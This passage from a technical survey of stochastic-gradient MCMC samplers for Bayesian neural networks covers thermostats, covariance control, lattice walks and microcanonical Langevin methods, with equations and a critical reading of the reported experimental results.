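| SGHMC | $w, p$ | $\gamma I$ for the momenta, 0 elsewhere | as in HMC |
| SGNHT | $w, p$, friction $\zeta$ | a constant for the momenta, 0 elsewhere | as in HMC, plus entries $\pm p/N$ linking $p$ and $\zeta$ |

SGNHT is the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat of Ding and colleagues. The recipe also shows why putting mini-batch gradients straight into HMC is a mistake. The noise on the momenta requires a nonzero $D$, which in turn requires a matching friction term, $-D\,\nabla H$, that this version of HMC lacks.

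The recipe guarantees the right distribution only in continuous time. A program introduces error because it takes finite steps with mini-batch gradients. Ma and colleagues rely on small steps or an estimate of the noise to limit this error, as SGHMC does.

### Adapting the step size

SGLD's step size must be small enough for the steepest part of the loss surface, which makes it needlessly small elsewhere. Some popular variants scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, object that these variants leave out the correction term $\Gamma$ because it takes a lot of computation, and so sample the wrong distribution. For one weight with a varying step scale $D(w)$, they sample from a density proportional to $e^{-U}/D$ instead of $e^{-U}$, which gives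 too much probability to places where the steps are small.

Rajpal and colleagues instead use one step size for all the weights and set it from a running average of the gradient's squared length. The step shrinks where the loss is steep and grows where it is flat. Since short steps produce too many samples where the loss is steep, they weight each sample in proportion to its step size. According to the abstract, this introduces no bias, but the paper's theorem allows a bias proportional to the step size. The theorem also assumes that $U$ has four bounded derivatives, which rules out networks with ReLU units.

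Rajpal and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a three-layer network and mini-batches of 100. With a Gaussian prior, it made almost no difference to accuracy (95.25% against 95.23% for SGLD). With a horseshoe prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, accuracy rose from 98.03% to 98.12% and the average negative log probability of the correct digit fell from 0.086 to 0.080. The accuracy gain amounts to only about nine more correct digits in 10,000, though they call the benefit substantial. Changing the prior made a much larger difference. The adaptive step seems more useful for stability, since it still worked at an average step of 0.5, while plain SGLD broke down at around that size.

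### Steps of a fixed length

Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, deal with sensitivity to the batch size. In their stochastic gradient lattice random walk (SGLRW), every weight moves by exactly $\sqrt{2h}$ at each step, and the gradient affects only the odds of its direction:

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac12 - \frac12\sqrt{\frac h2}\;\frac{\partial\tilde U}{\partial w_i}.$$

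The average move is $-h\,\partial\tilde U/\partial w_i$ and the average squared move is $2h$, matching SGLD at $T = 1$ to first order in $h$. Unlike in SGLD, a mini-batch with a poor gradient estimate cannot move a weight far in one step. Mini-batch errors average out completely for a single weight because the probability of each move is linear in the gradient. With many weights, some error remains because they share the same mini-batch, which correlates their moves.

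This works only while the formula gives a probability between 0 and 1. At $h = 0.01$, the noisy gradient must stay within about ±14. If the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 10$, the noisy gradient exceeds that limit about 16% of the time even where the true gradient is zero. The program then clips the probability, which reintroduces some bias.

Mensch and colleagues first tested SGLD and SGLRW on a linear regression with 20 parameters, whose posterior they could calculate exactly. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that posterior, where zero is a perfect match. With a base step of 0.001 and mini-batches of 64, the divergence was 0.84 for SGLD and 0.17 for SGLRW. With mini-batches of 8, the divergence was 19.9 for SGLD and 6.1 for SGLRW, so both were far from the posterior. At a step of 0.0001 with batches of 128 or more, both methods were about as accurate as the test could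 measure.

The results are less one-sided for a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer records. With a step size of 1 and single-example batches, SGLD failed completely, while SGLRW reached a divergence of 8.4. Mensch and colleagues say that SGLRW consistently outperforms SGLD here, but in their figures SGLD has the lower divergence at a step size of 0.1 for every batch size from 8 to 64. With batches of 32, the divergence was 0.25 for SGLD and 0.45 for SGLRW.

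The largest test was to classify film reviews using features from a language model with 350 million parameters. Only a small two-layer classifier was sampled, and the language model was kept fixed. With small batches, SGLD lost accuracy and SGLRW did not, but clipping the size of each gradient step in SGLD also prevented most of the drop. At larger step sizes, SGLRW gave better probabilities than clipped SGLD, with little difference in accuracy.

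## Thermostats that correct for mini-batch noise

SGHMC samples at the right temperature only if the user supplies a good estimate of the mini-batch noise. A thermostat makes this estimate unnecessary. Mini-batch noise raises the average kinetic energy of the weights above its correct value, which is known in advance, so the program can adjust the friction until the two match.

Forces in molecular simulations, like mini-batch gradients, can contain random errors of unknown size. In 2011, Jones and Leimkuhler showed that a Nosé–Hoover thermostat can remove the heat these errors add and still give the canonical distribution. Ding and colleagues introduced an equivalent method to machine learning in 2014 as the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT). Leimkuhler and Shang call it adaptive Langevin dynamics.

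### A friction that finds its own level

For $N$ weights with unit masses, the equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
dw_i &= p_i\,dt,\\
dp_i &= -\frac{\partial\tilde U}{\partial w_i}\,dt - \zeta\,p_i\,dt + \sqrt{2\gamma T}\;dB_i,\\
d\zeta &= \frac{1}{Q}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N p_i^2 - NT\Big)dt,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\nabla\tilde U$ is the mini-batch gradient. (The papers write $\xi$ for $\zeta$.) The second equation is Langevin dynamics with a variable friction $\zeta$. The constant $\gamma$ now sets only the strength of the injected noise. The third is the Nosé–Hoover feedback equation, which adjusts the friction.

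Suppose that the mini-batch noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight at every point. The stationary distribution is then

$$P(w,p,\zeta) \propto e^{-H(w,p)/T}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{Q(\zeta-\bar\zeta)^2}{2T}\Big), \qquad \bar\zeta = \gamma + \frac{h\sigma^2}{2T}.$$

The friction settles around the value that balances the injected noise plus the mini-batch noise, and the weights follow $e^{-U/T}$.

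The proof combines two earlier results. Per unit of time, the injected noise adds $2\gamma T$ to the variance of each momentum and the mini-batch noise adds $h\sigma^2$. The total is $2\bar\zeta T$, which is what Langevin dynamics with a constant friction $\bar\zeta$ requires. The friction $\zeta$ can be split into $\bar\zeta$ and the remainder $\zeta - \bar\zeta$. The constant part and the noise form ordinary Langevin dynamics, which preserve the canonical distribution. The remainder follows the plain Nosé–Hoover equations, which also preserve it, because subtracting a constant from $\zeta$ does not change its rate of change. The argument fails if $\bar\zeta$ differs between weights or changes as the weights move.

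In the earlier example with $h = 0.01$, $\gamma = 1$ and $T = 1$, a noise variance of 100 raised SGHMC's temperature to 1.5. Under SGNHT, the friction rises to 1.5 and the temperature returns to 1. Ding and colleagues set $Q = N$, so a small disturbance dies away in a few units of time, or a few hundred steps. SGNHT can therefore also approximately track noise that changes slowly over thousands of steps.

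Ding and colleagues demonstrated this on one weight whose potential energy has two wells. They injected no noise and set the gradient noise so that the correct friction was 1. Langevin dynamics with a fixed friction $\zeta$ then runs at a temperature of $1/\zeta$. With a friction of 10, the temperature was 0.1, far too low to cross a barrier about 4.3 above the deeper well, so the simulation got stuck in one well. With a friction of 0.1, the temperature was 10, and the weight moved almost at random. The thermostat quickly brought the friction to about 1, and a million samples then matched the true distribution about as well as those from a fixed friction of 1.

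The method needs momenta. Leimkuhler and Shang describe a similar feedback rule without momenta, in which $\zeta$ multiplies the gradient, and prove that it has the right stationary distribution. But this rule cannot be implemented with mini-batches, which give only the sum of the gradient and the noise, so $\zeta$ would multiply both. The thermostat avoids this problem by applying friction to the momenta, which are known exactly.

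Injected noise is useful even though mini-batches already add noise. Leimkuhler and Shang explain that the mini-batch contribution $h\sigma^2$ vanishes as the step size shrinks. Without injected noise, the dynamics would then approach the deterministic Nosé–Hoover thermostat, with its trapped trajectories. Injected noise prevents this, but it also raises the average friction, and too much friction turns the motion into a random walk.

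### Why a Nosé–Hoover chain is no substitute

A Nosé–Hoover thermostat's friction averages zero with full-batch gradients because the underlying motion already conserves energy. Noise in mini-batch gradients adds heat at every step, so the friction must be positive on average to remove it.

A single Nosé–Hoover thermostat that receives mini-batch gradients is SGNHT with $\gamma = 0$. A chain behaves differently because its second variable regulates the first. In a chain of two, the long-run average of $Q_1\zeta_1^2$ must equal $T$, which limits the friction to about $\sqrt{T/Q_1}$. For a million weights at $T = 1$ and $h = 0.01$, JAX MD's default mass is $Q_1 = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the limit is 0.001. Removing the heat from a noise variance of 100 requires a friction of 0.5, so the temperature would have to rise to about 500 before a friction of 0.001 could balance the heating. A longer chain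 loosens the limit, but its second variable still opposes a steady friction. Simmering's thermostat chain therefore needs exact or nearly exact gradients.

### The right average at the wrong temperatures

Real mini-batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Keep $h = 0.01$, $\gamma = 1$ and $T = 1$, but suppose that half the directions have a noise variance of 0 and the other half 200. The average is still 100, so the friction still settles at 1.5. If the two halves exchange no energy, the temperature in a direction with noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ is

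$$T_i = \frac{\gamma T + h\sigma_i^2/2}{\zeta},$$

which gives $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$ for the quiet directions and $2/1.5 \approx 1.33$ for the noisy ones. The average is exactly 1, so a check on the total kinetic energy finds nothing wrong. Near a quadratic minimum, however, the weights spread 18% too little in the quiet directions and 15% too much in the noisy ones.

SGHMC with no noise estimate would run the two halves at temperatures of 1 and 2. The thermostat divides both temperatures by 1.5, which leaves their ratio unchanged. It also makes the quiet directions too cold, whereas SGHMC would have run them at the correct temperature.

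Ding and colleagues anticipated unequal noise. Their general method replaces $\zeta$ with an $N \times N$ matrix of frictions, which settles around the matrix describing the total noise. But a million weights would need a trillion thermostat variables, and Ding and colleagues report that a single $\zeta$ works well in practice.

### One thermostat per weight

A compromise is multivariate SGNHT, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *High-Order Stochastic Gradient Thermostats for Bayesian Learning of Deep Models*, use for neural networks. Each weight has a thermostat of its own,

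$$\frac{d\zeta_i}{dt} = p_i^2 - 1,$$

at $T = 1$. In the example, the frictions settle around 1 for the quiet weights and 2 for the noisy ones, and both halves reach the right temperature. The extra computation is small because the thermostats need no new gradients. Each friction now fluctuates a great deal, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of the 0.001 of a single thermostat with $Q = N = 1{,}000{,}000$. A friction that averages 1 is therefore negative about 16% of the time. This does not change the stationary distribution, but it makes careful integration more important.

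Separate thermostats correct the noise only if it is independent between weights, but all the weights share the same mini-batch, so their noise can be correlated. Suppose two weights each have a noise variance of 100 and their errors are always identical. The noise variance is then 200 along the direction in which both weights increase together and 0 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. This is the previous example rotated by 45 degrees. At a friction of 1.5, each weight's kinetic energy is correct, so neither thermostat changes the friction. But if $U$ curves equally in both of these directions and the frictions fluctuate little, the kinetic energies along them stay at about 1.33 and 0.67 times the correct value.

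### One thermostat per layer

In 2019 Leimkuhler and colleagues applied the idea to whole layers, since the noise may differ between them. They wanted to make training faster and more reliable, so they used very low temperatures, typically 0.0001. Their main method, AdLaLa, uses an adaptive Langevin thermostat for the hidden layer and Langevin dynamics with a fixed friction for the output layer. If the two layers have different temperatures, the weights do not follow a canonical distribution at any single temperature.

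Leimkuhler and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on points from two interleaved spirals. With two turns per spiral, 20 hidden units and 500 training points, AdLaLa's test accuracy averaged 93.4% over 100 runs, compared with 83.7% for Adam, 79% for stochastic gradient descent and 78% for SGLD. Raising the output layer's friction from 0.5 to 10 lowered AdLaLa's accuracy to 85.5%. On MNIST, AdLaLa did not significantly outperform standard optimisers. Leimkuhler and colleagues suggest that the spirals create barriers in the loss surface that MNIST largely lacks. AdLaLa has more settings to choose than Adam, though they recommend default ranges for most.

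The same experiments tested whether AdLaLa needs injected noise. On spirals with four turns, it did no better than guessing without injected noise, but its accuracy came close to 100% with suitable noise and the other settings unchanged. At a temperature of 0.0001, the noise strength that worked (a $dB_i$ coefficient of 0.04) also raises the average friction by 8, so the gain could come from stronger damping as well as from better exploration.

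### Covariance control

Shang, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Covariance-Controlled Adaptive Langevin Thermostat for Large-Scale Bayesian Sampling*, correct the noise direction by direction. Let $\Sigma(w)$ be the covariance matrix of the mini-batch gradient. The method, CCAdL, adds a second friction term to the momentum equation:

$$-\frac{h}{2T}\,\Sigma(w)\,p\,dt.$$

This term removes heat in each direction as fast as the mini-batch noise adds it. The thermostat variable $\zeta$ then has to balance only the injected noise, so it settles around $\gamma$. In the example, the new term adds friction of 0 in the quiet directions and 1 in the noisy ones, and $\zeta$ adds 1 in both. The method can also handle noise that changes as the weights move, because the friction changes with the noise.

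Researchers disagree about SGNHT's assumption that the noise is constant. Ding and colleagues defend it for large datasets, where the posterior is narrow. Shang and colleagues reply that a narrow posterior does not make the covariance constant. The defense is reasonable once sampling has settled, because a smooth $\Sigma(w)$ changes little when the weights barely move. But it doesn't cover the approach to the posterior, and a network's posterior can be very wide in some directions. A single thermostat also requires the noise to be equal in all directions, which constant noise need not be.

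CCAdL again requires an estimate of the gradient noise. At each step, it computes the covariance of the individual examples' gradients within the mini-batch and multiplies it by $M^2/b$, where $M$ is the number of training examples and $b$ the batch size. It then averages the result over all the steps so far. For models with thousands of parameters, Shang and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the covariance, which leaves correlations between the noise in different parameters' gradients uncorrected.

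SGHMC also uses an estimate of $\Sigma$, but it subtracts the estimate from the injected noise, which sets a lower limit on the friction. CCAdL avoids this constraint by adding friction instead. If the estimate is poor, $\zeta$ still corrects the average temperature.

Shang and colleagues first estimated the mean and precision (one over the variance) of a normal distribution from 100 numbers, in batches of 10. The noise in this problem depends on the parameters. With $h = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 1$, the error in the sampled distribution was 0.0531 for SGHMC, 0.0044 for SGNHT and 0.0021 for CCAdL. Most of the improvement came from the thermostat, and covariance control roughly halved the remaining error. With a step ten times smaller and a friction ten times larger, SGHMC was the most accurate of the three, with an error of 0.0029, but its samples then took about 11 times as many steps to become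 independent.

### The order of operations

All these equations have to run in finite steps, and the order of the operations affects the accuracy. Ding and colleagues update the momenta, then the weights, then $\zeta$, each for a full step. Leimkuhler and Shang arrange the operations symmetrically:

1. Half a kick from the mini-batch gradient (B).
2. Half a drift of the weights (A).
3. Half an update of $\zeta$ (D).
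4. A full step of friction and injected noise (O).
5. The three halves again in reverse order.

This gives the scheme its name, BADODAB. The O operation solves its equation exactly for a fixed $\zeta$:

$$p \leftarrow e^{-\zeta h}\,p + \sqrt{\frac{\gamma T\,(1 - e^{-2\zeta h})}{\zeta}}\;R,$$

where $R$ is a standard Gaussian random number for each weight. The formula also holds when $\zeta$ is negative. Like velocity Verlet, BADODAB needs only one new gradient per step, the same as the simpler scheme.

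Leimkuhler and Shang first compared the two schemes with exact gradients, on 500 particles that repel each other like compressed springs. The symmetric scheme estimated the average potential energy at least ten times as accurately. Its error fell with the square of the step size, or with the fourth power when friction was strong and the thermostat mass was large. The simpler scheme's error fell only in proportion to the step size, and the scheme became unstable at a step of about 0.08. Symmetry alone does not guarantee the best accuracy, since two of the symmetric orderings they tried were about ten times as accurate as the rest.

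Leimkuhler and Shang expect both schemes to have errors generally proportional to the step size when gradients come from mini-batches, so symmetry reduces the error more than it improves the rate at which the error shrinks with the step size. When they estimated the mean of a normal distribution from 100 data points in batches of 10, the symmetric scheme matched the simpler scheme's accuracy at twice the step size. In a logistic regression with three parameters, 1,000 data points and batches of 100, the symmetric scheme allowed steps nearly four times as large and was at least ten times as accurate at equal step sizes. The simpler scheme became unstable just above a step size of 0.02.

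On the logistic regression, Leimkuhler and Shang also report that the symmetric scheme at a step size of 0.1 was more accurate than SGLD at 0.01. The better accuracy is an advantage, but they count the result as an efficiency gain of more than 90%, which is too generous. An SGLD step of 0.01 moves the weights about as far as a momentum step of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.01} \approx 0.14$, so the tenfold larger step does not mean ten times fewer gradients for the same exploration.

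Li and colleagues compared a symmetric scheme for multivariate SGNHT with the usual one. On Ding's two-well problem, the symmetric scheme matched the true distribution more closely at step sizes from 0.001 to 0.3. At a step size of 0.2, the usual scheme put too many samples near the most probable point.

### Stabilising covariance control

CCAdL originally used a simple non-symmetric scheme, which becomes unstable at large step sizes. Wei and Shang (2026), in *Improving the stability of the covariance-controlled adaptive Langevin thermostat*, attribute at least part of this instability to the running average of the covariance. Each new estimate makes up only $1/t$ of the average at step $t$, so after 10,000 steps the average hardly responds to new data. The friction is then based on the covariance averaged over past weight settings, although the actual noise depends on the current one.

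CCAdL's friction step can also be unstable. In a direction with noise variance $\lambda$, the original scheme multiplies the momentum by $1 - h^2\lambda/(2T)$ at each step. If $h^2\lambda/(2T)$ exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, so the friction step reverses the momentum and makes it larger. At $h = 0.01$ and $T = 1$, this happens when the noise has a standard deviation above 200.

The modified method drops the running average and uses the covariance from the current mini-batch. It also replaces the simple friction step with the exact solution for a fixed $\Sigma$,

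$$p \leftarrow e^{-h^2\Sigma/(2T)}\,p.$$

In each direction the factor is now $e^{-h^2\lambda/(2T)}$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Friction can stop the momentum but never reverse it.

The exponential of a million-by-million matrix would be far too large to compute, but the program needs only its product with one vector. Wei and Shang first subtract the average diagonal entry from the matrix, which they can handle as an ordinary number. They then divide the remaining exponent into $s$ equal parts and apply each part in turn through the first few terms of the series

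$$e^X p = p + Xp + \tfrac12 X(Xp) + \cdots.$$

Each term requires only a product of $\Sigma$ with a vector, which a program can compute from the gradients of the individual examples without forming $\Sigma$. For a million weights and a batch of 128, it would store 128 million numbers instead of a trillion. Ordinary training code usually computes only the sum of these gradients, so obtaining them individually takes extra work.

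Wei and Shang arrange the operations as BAODCDOAB, where C is the new covariance friction. Each iteration takes half steps of the kick (B), the drift (A), the thermostat friction with its injected noise (O), and the update of $\zeta$ (D), then a full step of C, then the same half steps in reverse order. C is the most complicated operation, and this order applies it only once per iteration. They say that if the noise is Gaussian, the sampling error falls with the square of the step size, which is harder to achieve with mini-batches than with exact gradients.

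The clearest test is a linear regression with 100 parameters and 10,000 data points, because its posterior is known exactly. With batches of 500, the modified method came closest to the true posterior at every step size tested, and CCAdL did almost as well at small step sizes. At a step size of 0.005, SGHMC and CCAdL diverged, but the modified method remained stable.

The other tests have no exact answer. Wei and Shang used logistic regression to separate handwritten 7s from 9s and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They also trained discriminative restricted Boltzmann machines, which are small nonlinear classifiers, on two datasets. The model for "letter" has 26 classes and 4,326 parameters, and the model for "acoustic" has 3 classes and 1,083 parameters. The table gives some of the log losses on test data (lower is better), with a dash where the method failed numerically.

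| Task | $\gamma$ | Step size | SGHMC | SGNHT | CCAdL | Modified CCAdL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 9 | 1 | 0.00012 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Digits 7 and 9 | 1 | 0.0005 | 3.35 | 0.24 | – | 0.16 |
| Digits 7 and 9 | 1 | 0.0012 | infinite | 0.29 | – | 0.16 |
| Cats and dogs | 1 | 0.001 | 8.90 | 0.85 | – | 0.68 |
| Letter | 1 | 0.025 | 2.43 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 |
| Letter | 10 | 0.025 | 0.37 | 0.34 | – | 0.28 |
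| Acoustic | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.64 | – | 0.57 |
| Acoustic | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.63 | 0.64 | – | 0.59 |

The modified method is clearly more stable than CCAdL, but the size of the gain is less certain. Wei and Shang say that its largest usable step on the digits is more than ten times that of CCAdL. They compare 0.0012 with 0.0001, the largest step in the 2015 paper. In their own experiment, however, CCAdL still worked at 0.00012 and failed at the next step they tried, 0.0005, so the improvement is at least 2.4 times. It could be larger, since the modified method had not failed at 0.0012.

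At the smallest step size, CCAdL converged slightly faster on the digit data and had a slightly lower loss, so the modification does not improve accuracy there. On the letter data, SGNHT did better than the modified method with $\gamma = 1$ at all three step sizes tested, but the modified method with $\gamma = 10$ was the best of the four, so its results can still depend strongly on the injected noise. In the charts of test error for the letter data, the modified method's error rate stays about the same as the step size grows, while the error rates of SGHMC and SGNHT increase.

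These log losses measure sampling accuracy only indirectly. Wei and Shang average the losses of the individual sampled models, instead of averaging their predictions first as an ensemble would. A sampler that runs too hot therefore scores badly, but one that runs too cold could score well. For cats and dogs, the modified method's loss of 0.68 is barely better than the 0.69 from giving each class equal probability, and SGNHT's 0.85 and SGHMC's 8.90 are worse.

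The modified method changes the covariance estimate, the friction step and the order of operations at once. Wei and Shang compare it only with the original CCAdL and the two older samplers, so their results cannot show which change gives the stability. Testing a version that keeps the running average but uses the exponential would help separate the effects of these changes. Comparing the samplers by passes through the data, as Wei and Shang do, also leaves out the extra time for computing individual gradients and the matrix exponential.

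The largest model has 4,326 parameters, and its mini-batches contain 1,000 examples. In a network with a million weights and a batch of 128, the covariance from one batch is nonzero in at most 127 directions. Over many small steps, the friction would still average out to about the right amount in every direction. It might not at large steps, which are the method's main advantage, because the exponential can at most stop the momentum in those few directions.

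## The case for short sampling runs started from trained networks

A sampler that starts from random weights spends much of its run finding weights that fit the data, which optimisers already do well. Sommer and Rügamer therefore train several networks from different random starts with an ordinary optimiser, then begin a short sampling run from each. The ensemble consists of the sampled networks from all the runs. Because the different starts cover the loss surface widely, each run only has to explore the area around one trained network.

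Proponents of short runs say that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as the initial training and now takes about as long as training. This is roughly right, since published runtimes for these methods range from slightly less than the training time to about four times as long.

The best evidence offered for these short runs is a comparison that accounts for computation. On a small regression problem about aerofoil noise, 1,000 networks from a single run predicted about as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to produce. Predictions were scored by log pointwise predictive density (LPPD), the average log probability that an ensemble gives to held-out data. However, the comparison covers only one dataset and one network architecture, with three hidden layers of 16 units.

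### Leaving out the accept-or-reject test

These samplers omit HMC's Metropolis test. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) explains why by dividing the error of a sampled prediction into three parts: initialisation error, which remains when a run still depends on where it started; discretisation error, which comes from the finite step size; and Monte Carlo error, which comes from the finite number of samples. The test removes only the discretisation error, and it slows the sampler down, which increases the other two.

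The accept-reject test slows the sampler because the energy error of a trajectory grows with the number of weights, so a larger network needs smaller steps to keep the same acceptance rate. The test also tends to reject too many proposals when a run starts far from the posterior. Without the test, a modest reduction in step size makes the discretisation error small compared with the other errors. Sommer and Rügamer add that a short run explores only a small region, so fine control of this error matters less.

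With full-batch gradients, network size is a fairly weak reason to skip the Metropolis test. For leapfrog steps and independent weights, the variance of the energy error over a trajectory of fixed length grows as $Nh^4$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $h$ is the step size. A network 100 times as large therefore needs steps only about 3.2 times smaller to keep the same variance. Mini-batches give a much stronger reason, because the test needs the whole dataset. A discretisation error smaller than the initialisation error is little reassurance if the initialisation error is large.

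### Motion at constant speed

Microcanonical Langevin dynamics is a recent full-batch sampler that needs neither a thermostat nor friction. In physics, a microcanonical system has a fixed total energy. Ordinary Hamiltonian motion at fixed energy gives the weights the wrong distribution, but Robnik and colleagues found in 2023 that a different Hamiltonian gives them the right one. At $T = 1$, the equations are

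$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\Big(-\frac{\nabla U}{N-1}\,dt + \eta\,dB\Big), \qquad |u| = 1,$$

where $u$ is the direction of motion and $\eta$ sets the strength of the injected noise. The matrix $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of any push that lies along $u$. The gradient and the noise can therefore turn the weights but never speed them up or slow them down.

A version of the cloud argument for the Nosé–Hoover thermostat shows why the weights follow $e^{-U}$. Without noise, the gradient turns every direction of motion downhill. This makes a small cloud of points on the sphere of possible directions expand at the rate $u\cdot\nabla U$, which is negative when the weights are moving downhill. The log density along the trajectory must therefore change at the rate $-u\cdot\nabla U$. $-U$ changes at the same rate, so the density $e^{-U}$, with all directions equally likely, stays the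 same. The factor $1/(N-1)$ makes the two rates match.

The constant energy is

$$E = U(w) + (N-1)\ln|\Pi|,$$

where $\Pi$ is a momentum that points along $u$. Its size grows as the weights go downhill, but their speed stays at 1. A program needs $|\Pi|$ only to check how well its steps conserve $E$.

Since the speed is fixed, there is no kinetic energy for a thermostat to regulate. The injected noise randomly changes the direction of motion but not the speed, so it needs no friction to balance it. The dynamics preserve the same distribution for every $\eta$, including $\eta = 0$, but without noise they may not explore all of it. For example, if $U$ is a perfectly round bowl and $\eta = 0$, $w$ and $u$ never leave the plane where they started, as also happens with identical oscillators under a Nosé–Hoover thermostat.

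Sommer and colleagues started this sampler from trained networks and called the method MILE. Each run takes 50,000 tuning steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two full-batch gradients per step, so the total is always 120,000 gradients and the runtime is predictable. In their tests, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that sets the length of each trajectory automatically, used about 1.1 million gradients.

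The sampling runs are short in the sense that they finish quickly on small problems, but they take 120,000 passes through the data. When Sommer and colleagues ran MILE on increasingly large subsets of one dataset, sampling time grew roughly with the square of the number of examples, which they suspect is due to hardware memory limits.

On six small regression problems, MILE had a higher LPPD than both the deep ensemble it started from and a similar method using NUTS. Sampling took between 0.95 and 4 times as long as training. On bicycle hire data, it took 5.4 minutes, compared with 48 for NUTS, although NUTS was slightly faster on one of the smallest problems. The gains in classification were smaller. For a convolutional network with 61,706 weights on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose from 91.8% for the deep ensemble to 92.5%. A small attention network trained from scratch on film reviews showed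 no gain.

### Using mini-batch noise to turn the weights

If injected noise of any strength is harmless, the noise in mini-batch gradients might be able to replace it. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that it can in the limit of small steps, provided that the noise is equally strong in all directions. Their method, SMILE, adds no noise of its own and needs no friction.

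They also prove that the unequal noise of real mini-batches changes the distribution. Because the speed is fixed, a push along the current direction of motion has no effect. When the weights are moving in a noisy direction, much of the noise therefore has no effect and they tend to carry on, whereas the noise soon turns them away from a quiet direction. As a result, they spend too much time moving in the noisy directions.

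Preconditioning remedies this by rescaling the weights. The program keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the noise in each weight's gradient and works with $w_i' = \sigma_iw_i$, apart from a common factor. The gradient with respect to $w_i'$ is the original gradient divided by $\sigma_i$, so its noise is equally strong for every weight. This version, called pSMILE, ignores correlations between the weights' noise. Its derivation also treats $\sigma_i$ as constant, the same kind of omission that Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang criticise in adaptive versions of SGLD.

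Sommer and colleagues first sampled three ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, adding artificial noise stronger than the typical gradient. Each method made ten runs of a million steps. For a Gaussian whose variances range from 0.01 to 100, the table gives the squared error in the average of $w_i^2$, divided by the variance of $w_i^2$, so lower is better. Full-batch microcanonical sampling scored 0.0001.

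| Artificial noise | SGLD | SGHMC | SMILE | pSMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Unequal | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Unequal and correlated | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Unequal, correlated and changing with position | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.093 |

As the theory predicts, SMILE is the most accurate method with noise that is equal in all directions and the least accurate with the two constant kinds of unequal noise. Preconditioning removes most of the error, but pSMILE remains hundreds of times less accurate than the full-batch sampler. The theory does not explain why rescaling individual weights helps so much with correlated noise, since rescaling cannot make that noise equal in all directions.

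The results were less clear on a banana-shaped distribution. With correlated noise, pSMILE (0.070) was hardly better than SGLD (0.074), and with noise that changed with position, pSMILE was no better than SMILE. For every method, the experimenters picked the step size that gave the result closest to the known answer, which nobody can do with a real network.

They then compared the methods on regression, using networks with about 700 weights and ten runs per method. The table shows each method's LPPD for the same number of passes through the data.

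| Method | Aerofoil noise | Bicycle hire | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILE (full-batch) | 0.665 | 0.226 | 2.204 |
| SGHMC | 0.177 | 0.145 | 1.063 |
| SMILE | 0.497 | 0.167 | 1.287 |
| pSMILE | 0.633 | 0.221 | 2.018 |

Sommer and colleagues' claim that pSMILE closes the gap to MILE entirely is fair for the first two datasets, but on building energy the remaining difference of 0.19 is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations. The mini-batch methods also made no fewer passes through the data than MILE in this comparison. When they took only as many steps as MILE, and so made far fewer passes, pSMILE's scores fell to 0.438, 0.185 and 1.666, though it still beat SGHMC by a wide margin on all three datasets.

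### Rejecting steps with unusual energy errors

Both methods failed on a larger network, a ResNet with 428,000 weights, at every fixed step size the experimenters tried. The weights moved into regions of very high loss. To prevent this, Sommer and colleagues use the energy $E$, which would stay constant if the motion were simulated exactly, so the change in $E$ over a step measures the error in that step.

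The program keeps running averages of the mean and standard deviation of $|\Delta E|$ and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers. It then applies two rules:

- If $|\Delta E|$ exceeds the 98th percentile of the fitted distribution, the program returns the weights to their previous position and sets the momentum to zero.
- If $|\Delta E|$ falls in the lowest 3.3%, the step size grows by 2%. If it falls in the highest 6.7%, the step size shrinks by 2%.

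With a good fit, the step size shrinks twice as often as it grows, which favours stability.

Without the rejection rule, SMILE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The rule involves no comparison of probabilities and does not restore the correct distribution, so it is not a Metropolis test. According to the update formula, a momentum of zero also makes the next step start straight down the mini-batch gradient. About one step in 50 therefore behaves like ordinary training, which probably pulls the samples towards lower loss.

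The paper's formulas contain two errors that matter to anyone programming the method. The printed update defines its unit vector with the wrong sign, which would turn the weights uphill. The formulas for the gamma distribution's shape and scale are also swapped.

### Image classifiers with millions of weights

The main tests used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a set of about 13,000 photographs in ten classes. One comparison method was cyclical SGLD, which repeatedly raises the step size to explore and then lowers it to collect samples. The Brier score in the table is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

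| Network | Method | LPPD | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 89.95% | 0.155 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.40% | 0.126 |
| | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.04% | 0.139 |
| | SMILE | −0.276 | 91.01% | 0.134 |
| | pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.35% | 0.126 |
| Vision transformer | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.88% | 0.337 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | −0.782 | 76.38% | 0.333 |
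| | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.78% | 0.344 |
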